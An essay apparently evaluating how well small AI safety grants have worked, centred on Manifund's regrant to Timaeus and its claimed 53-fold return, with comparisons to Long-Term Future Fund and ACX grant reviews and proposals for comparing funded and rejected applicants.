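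Nearly everyone in the field was also raising more money by 2026. Coefficient Giving expects its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding to be about six times what they were in 2024. A group that kept its share of that money would have raised about six times as much. Investors usually compare a stock's return with the market's, and on that basis the 53 falls to about 9 and the stake to about $1.3 million.

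### What would have happened without the regrants

Timaeus had other possible sources of funding besides the regrantors. In its proposal on Manifund, the team said it had no other money yet but had applied to SFF and to another grant programme, Lightspeed. Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, thought Timaeus would probably have got its other funding anyway, and credited the regrants with an earlier start and more financial security. Richardson works for Manifund, which makes this a notable concession. In the same review, Austin Chen recalled that regrantors held back from funding both Timaeus and Apollo Research because everyone thought the groups were obviously good but nobody knew whose budget the money should come from. If so, another regrantor might well have stepped in.

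Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, gives the regrants more credit. He says they let the team start months earlier, and he is "pretty sure" that having public backers helped it raise money from SFF and others. He is well placed to know, but a founder has little reason to play down a funder's help.

A rough calculation can account for these doubts. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Timaeus would never have reached Resolution without the regrants, and that the $32 million does 1.3 times as much good there as in its next-best use. As in the earlier example of a seed grant, only the extra 0.3 counts.

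**0.10 × $32 million × (1.3 − 1) = $960,000**

That is still almost seven times what the regrantors gave, which is an excellent result if both guesses are right. If Coefficient would have found an equally good use for the $32 million, this part of the value is zero, and the head start is the only value left.

Manifund thinks a head start is very valuable in itself. It cites AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. But starting three months earlier in 2023 helps Timaeus at that point only if it is still three months further along than it would otherwise have been. A group can easily lose such a lead while it waits for its next grant or looks for someone to hire.

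### What Timaeus found

Resolution has not yet spent its $160 million, so the money can't be evidence that anyone has made AI safer. The research Timaeus has already done is better evidence, and it is respectable but much less impressive than a 53-fold return.

The 2023 project tested whether studying how a network changes during training could help people understand the finished model. According to Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the team found abrupt changes in small models and a series of gentler stages in larger ones. It also developed a way to measure how far one can alter a model's internal settings before its behaviour changes much. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and informally advised Timaeus, credited it with making this kind of research more popular. He also said he hadn't examined the theory closely and had seen other elegant theories of neural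 networks explain little.

In 2024 Timaeus asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 to carry out four more projects and received $80,680. In an unusually frank closing report in August 2026, Timaeus said it hadn't built the planned detector for hidden "backdoors" in models, although someone else had succeeded with a similar project. It also hadn't done the planned study of "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. Work on the other two projects contributed to papers, but in a different form from the one proposed. Hoogland blamed the funding shortfall and changes in priorities.

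Timaeus raised 12% of its target in a public appeal, but funding from SFF, Coefficient and the AI Security Institute kept it running. This suggests that by 2024 its survival no longer depended on donors on the platform.

### Manifund's other successes

Manifund lists five more successes, counting Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom as one because they ended up working together.

| Recipient | Regrants | What happened later |
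|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | DeepMind and Anthropic use its tools for looking inside AI models |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | Released SAE Lens, a software library for the same kind of research, and now leads work on model transparency at the AI Security Institute |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August–December 2023 | Grew from 8 people to about 40 and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release |
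| ChinaTalk | $38,000, September 2023–August 2024 | Grew from a part-time newsletter on China and technology to five full-time staff |
| Rob Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Founded Eleos AI a year later, which has raised over $2m and assessed the welfare of Claude Opus 4 |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | Became the standard test of whether researchers have removed dangerous knowledge from a model |

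Neuronpedia is one of the more convincing cases, because people outside the group chose to use what it made. The $2,500 was for a game, but that plan came to nothing, and Neuronpedia only later turned to research tools. A reviewer who checked whether it had delivered what it promised would have marked it as a failure.

ChinaTalk's grant was slightly larger than its previous annual budget of $35,000, and it let the founder, Jordan Schneider, do less paid consulting. Joel Becker, who recommended the grant, thought philanthropists were avoiding China partly for political reasons, so other backers would have been harder to find. ChinaTalk's audience grew from 26,000 to 51,000 by early 2025, and the newsletter was writing about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media. But it was already doing well when the money came, so some of that growth would have happened anyway.

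Manifund is less excited about Apollo, which had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. It estimates a roughly tenfold return, based on an investment round that it believes raised around $20 million for Apollo's company in 2026. But investors expect to make money, so their investment suggests that Apollo can sell its services, not necessarily that it reduces risk.

The start-up comparison can give strange results, as Long's grant shows. He raised $12,020 in 2023, which paid for a few weeks of an established philosopher's time. Eleos has since raised at least $2 million. Treating that as a single round gives a return of about 166, three times the figure for Timaeus, and makes Becker's $7,200 worth $1.2 million. But Long's doctorate, his earlier research and a year of other work must have mattered far more to the people who later funded Eleos.

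### The rest of the portfolio

In 2025 Richardson also picked out three regrants that seemed a poor fit for the programme.

| Recipient | Regrant | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner | The plan was confidential, Epoch already had large funders, and a new benchmark might help companies build more capable models |
| Center for AI Safety | $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks | Hendrycks runs the organisation and was giving to its own project, a publication now called *AI Frontiers* |
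| SaferAI | $100,000 from Adam Gleave | Its leaders seemed too inexperienced for its rapid growth, and it had other funders |

Some of these objections have good answers. SaferAI could not take money from Open Philanthropy, so it had fewer funders to approach, and Gleave called it one of the very few European policy groups to have made headway. Hendrycks replied that *AI Frontiers* was only two weeks old. He said his earlier grant to the WMDP benchmark was similar and was a better test because more time had passed. Manifund now counts that grant among its successes. A regrant can therefore be a poor use of the programme and still produce something valuable, and Chen stressed that none of the three was necessarily a bad grant.

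Manifund has published a list of successes and a list of poor fits, but neither is a list of failures. The successes account for about $741,000, or 15% of the $5.1 million that regrantors have given away, and the poor fits account for another 11%. Manifund chose the successes by having an AI model rank all its regrants in hindsight, then taking the top five and the eighth.

If the stake in Timaeus were really worth $7.6 million, the whole programme would have paid for itself even if every other project had achieved nothing, provided none did harm. But one success is weak evidence of how the next set of grants would turn out. Manifund counts 331 regrants to 201 projects. If each project had a 1 in 201 chance of becoming another Timaeus, a second programme of the same size and quality would have a 37% chance of producing none.

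Donors also hear most about programmes that had a big success. If ten equally good funders each back 200 projects, several may have no success like Timaeus to report, and a donor who compares the funders' best results will mistake luck for good judgement.

Manifund could check more of its record than most funders could, because every regrant has a public page. Of its regrantors' 331 grants, 185 date from before April 2025 and are old enough to review. The other 146 are too recent to judge well.

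### Reviews that begin with every grant

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at two rounds of grants from November 2018 and April 2019. By then, recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Of the 28 grants, Sempere left out five, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and searched for the other 23 on Google and two forums.

| Result | Grants | Money |
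|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| As expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Worse than hoped | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (14%) |
| Too little information to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |

Between 48% and 74% of the grants did at least as well as expected, depending on how the six projects with unknown outcomes turned out. Measured by money, the range is wider, at 41% to 76%. Sempere at first suspected that a project with no trace online had failed, but found after contacting some of the recipients that several had done work that was unpublished or hard to find, so the unknown projects can't be assumed to have failed.

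Two examples show how much the ratings depended on judgement. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average audience rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000. Sempere rated that grant "as expected", relying largely on the organiser's statement that it had kept the centre open until it could support itself.

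"Expected" is also a different standard for each grant. A long shot can beat expectations while achieving much less than a safe project that only meets them. One of the 23 grants could have done more good than the other 22 put together and the table would look the same, so it is hard to say whether 48% is good. Sempere found the results a little disappointing, but thought they might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Someone who expects nearly all the benefit to come from rare successes could equally conclude that the fund should have taken more risk.

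Sempere's most useful finding for a donor is that applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to succeed much more often. But favouring them rewards people who can afford to work unpaid first.

The 23 grants are under 3% of the more than 820 that the fund made before it closed, and commenters warned Sempere that the fund had already changed a lot between 2018 and 2021. EA Funds says the successor fund's quarterly reports will assess impact and include confidential grants only in the totals. If those totals give the number of failures, donors will be able to work out the failure rate, which they can't do from a list of highlights.

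Scott Alexander has asked all recipients in his first two grant rounds for updates, though many of their projects have nothing to do with AI. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* begins with the 2021 round, in which the recipients of six of the first 24 grants sent no new report, about the same proportion as Sempere's unknowns. Many recipients said Alexander's request had gone to their spam folders, so a missing report is again weak evidence that a project failed.

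The replies are often hard to score. One team dropped its software for checking drug trials and moved into AI safety research. Another asked Seattle voters to adopt a new voting system, but they passed a rival reform that the city council had put on the same ballot to compete with it. Alexander couldn't decide whether this counted as a success. One researcher returned the money after finding that the work would cost more than expected. The project failed, but that is still a good result for a donor who can spend the money again.

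### Effects that take longer than three years

Even a complete review can come too early to show a grant's full effects. Small donors supplied much of the Singularity Institute's budget in its first decade. Its technical papers from those years, apart from the work on decision theory, have had little visible influence on today's research. But the institute also created the forum LessWrong, and several people now in the field came through its programmes.

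The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that opened at Oxford in 2005, had a similar history. Toby Ord worked there when he helped to start Giving What We Can. The institute's founder, Nick Bostrom, spent years building the academic reputation that later won a wide audience for *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of AI. GiveWell's early supporters were paying for research on global health charities, but the organisation gave rise to what is now the largest AI safety funder. None of these organisations would have scored well in 2010 if judged on their AI safety results.

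These histories suggest that a grant's largest effects may come from the people it brings together. They are weak evidence about how often that happens, because they cover only organisations that became important. A fair history would include groups from the same years that disappeared, and estimate where Ord and Bostrom would have worked otherwise. It would also need a judgement about how much credit donors deserve for effects that nobody foresaw.

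### Large grants on the same measures

Coefficient also cites successes at established organisations, such as Redwood's pioneering work on AI control and Epoch's widely used data. But these too are the funder's own examples, and the work earned the groups their large grants and was not funded by them. Coefficient has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million since the start of 2026, so their results are years away.

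Manifund's measure would make large grants look bad whatever they achieved. Epoch's new grant is worth almost $23 million a year. For a donor to get a 53-fold return on that, Epoch would have to raise about $1.2 billion a year, more than Coefficient gave the whole field in 2025. Timaeus could multiply its income so many times because it started with so little money.

Later fundraising can also make a grant look better than its results justify. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, and in 2021 two cryptocurrency investors gave it more than five times as much. The 2017 grant would therefore count as a good investment under Manifund's method. But MIRI has since moved mostly from research into advocacy. The research may still have been worth trying, but the later donations don't show whether it was.

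### What a fair comparison needs

A funder that wanted to know how much good its grants did would have to list every grant on the day it was made, including those that can't be public, and choose dates for checking them before the results came in. The choice of dates can greatly change the result. Two years after the regrants, Timaeus had grown about sixfold by the measure in the table's last row. A year later, after the Resolution grant, Manifund could report 53-fold growth.

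The funder should also write down in advance what would count as success. For a research group, that might be a result someone outside the group uses within two years. It helps to score whether the recipient did the promised work separately from whether the recipient did anything valuable, since Neuronpedia would pass only the second test. The reviewer should also record harm, and count people who don't reply as unknown rather than leaving them out.

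The hardest part of judging early grants is finding out what would have happened without the money. Applicants who only just missed out are the best guide, because they resemble those who only just got funded. Suppose a fund gives $40,000 to each of 40 applicants just above its cutoff and also follows 40 just below it. After two years, 24 of the first group and 16 of the second have produced something that others use. About 16 of the 24 funded successes would probably have happened anyway, so the fund's $1.6 million produced about eight extra successes at $200,000 each. Counting all 24 would put the figure at $67,000.

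Some of the 16 rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere. The comparison should include them, because their finding other funding shows how replaceable the fund was. But it doesn't count the $40,000 that each grant may have left another funder to spend on something else.

Funders already have the names they would need to follow up rejected applicants. In 2025 Alexander turned down 612 applicants, and one reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested asking such people how far they had got without a grant. The borderline applications in the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* would be the right ones to study, but the fund altered the details to protect applicants, so only its former managers could trace them.

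The grantmaking.ai round of 2026 may be the most promising place to start, because a researcher could compare the 33 projects it funded with the 58 that its reviewers endorsed but could not fund. Those 58 rejected applicants have little reason to fill in a form, but paying each $100 to do so would cost $5,800, or 0.6% of what the round gave away.

The funded projects were probably somewhat better to begin with, which would make the grants look more effective than they were. In a future round, the organisers could fund the clear favourites and draw lots among projects that the reviewers found equally good. They would lose very little if the reviewers couldn't tell those projects apart.

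One such round would still be too small. Even if a grant doubled a project's chance of success from 20% to 40%, comparing 33 projects with 58 would have only about an even chance of showing a difference too large to put down to luck. Four rounds of that size would almost always show such a difference. Rare successes are harder to study. If one project in 200 does as well as Timaeus, a group of 33 has a 15% chance of containing one. These comparisons can show whether grants help people finish useful work, but donors hoping for an enormous success would need records from thousands of projects.

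Evaluating large grants requires a different method, because there aren't 40 groups like Redwood just below Coefficient's funding bar. Redwood could list now the experiments it would drop if it had $1 million less a year. In 2028 an outside reviewer could compare the results of those experiments with the results of 25 grants of $40,000 made in the same month.
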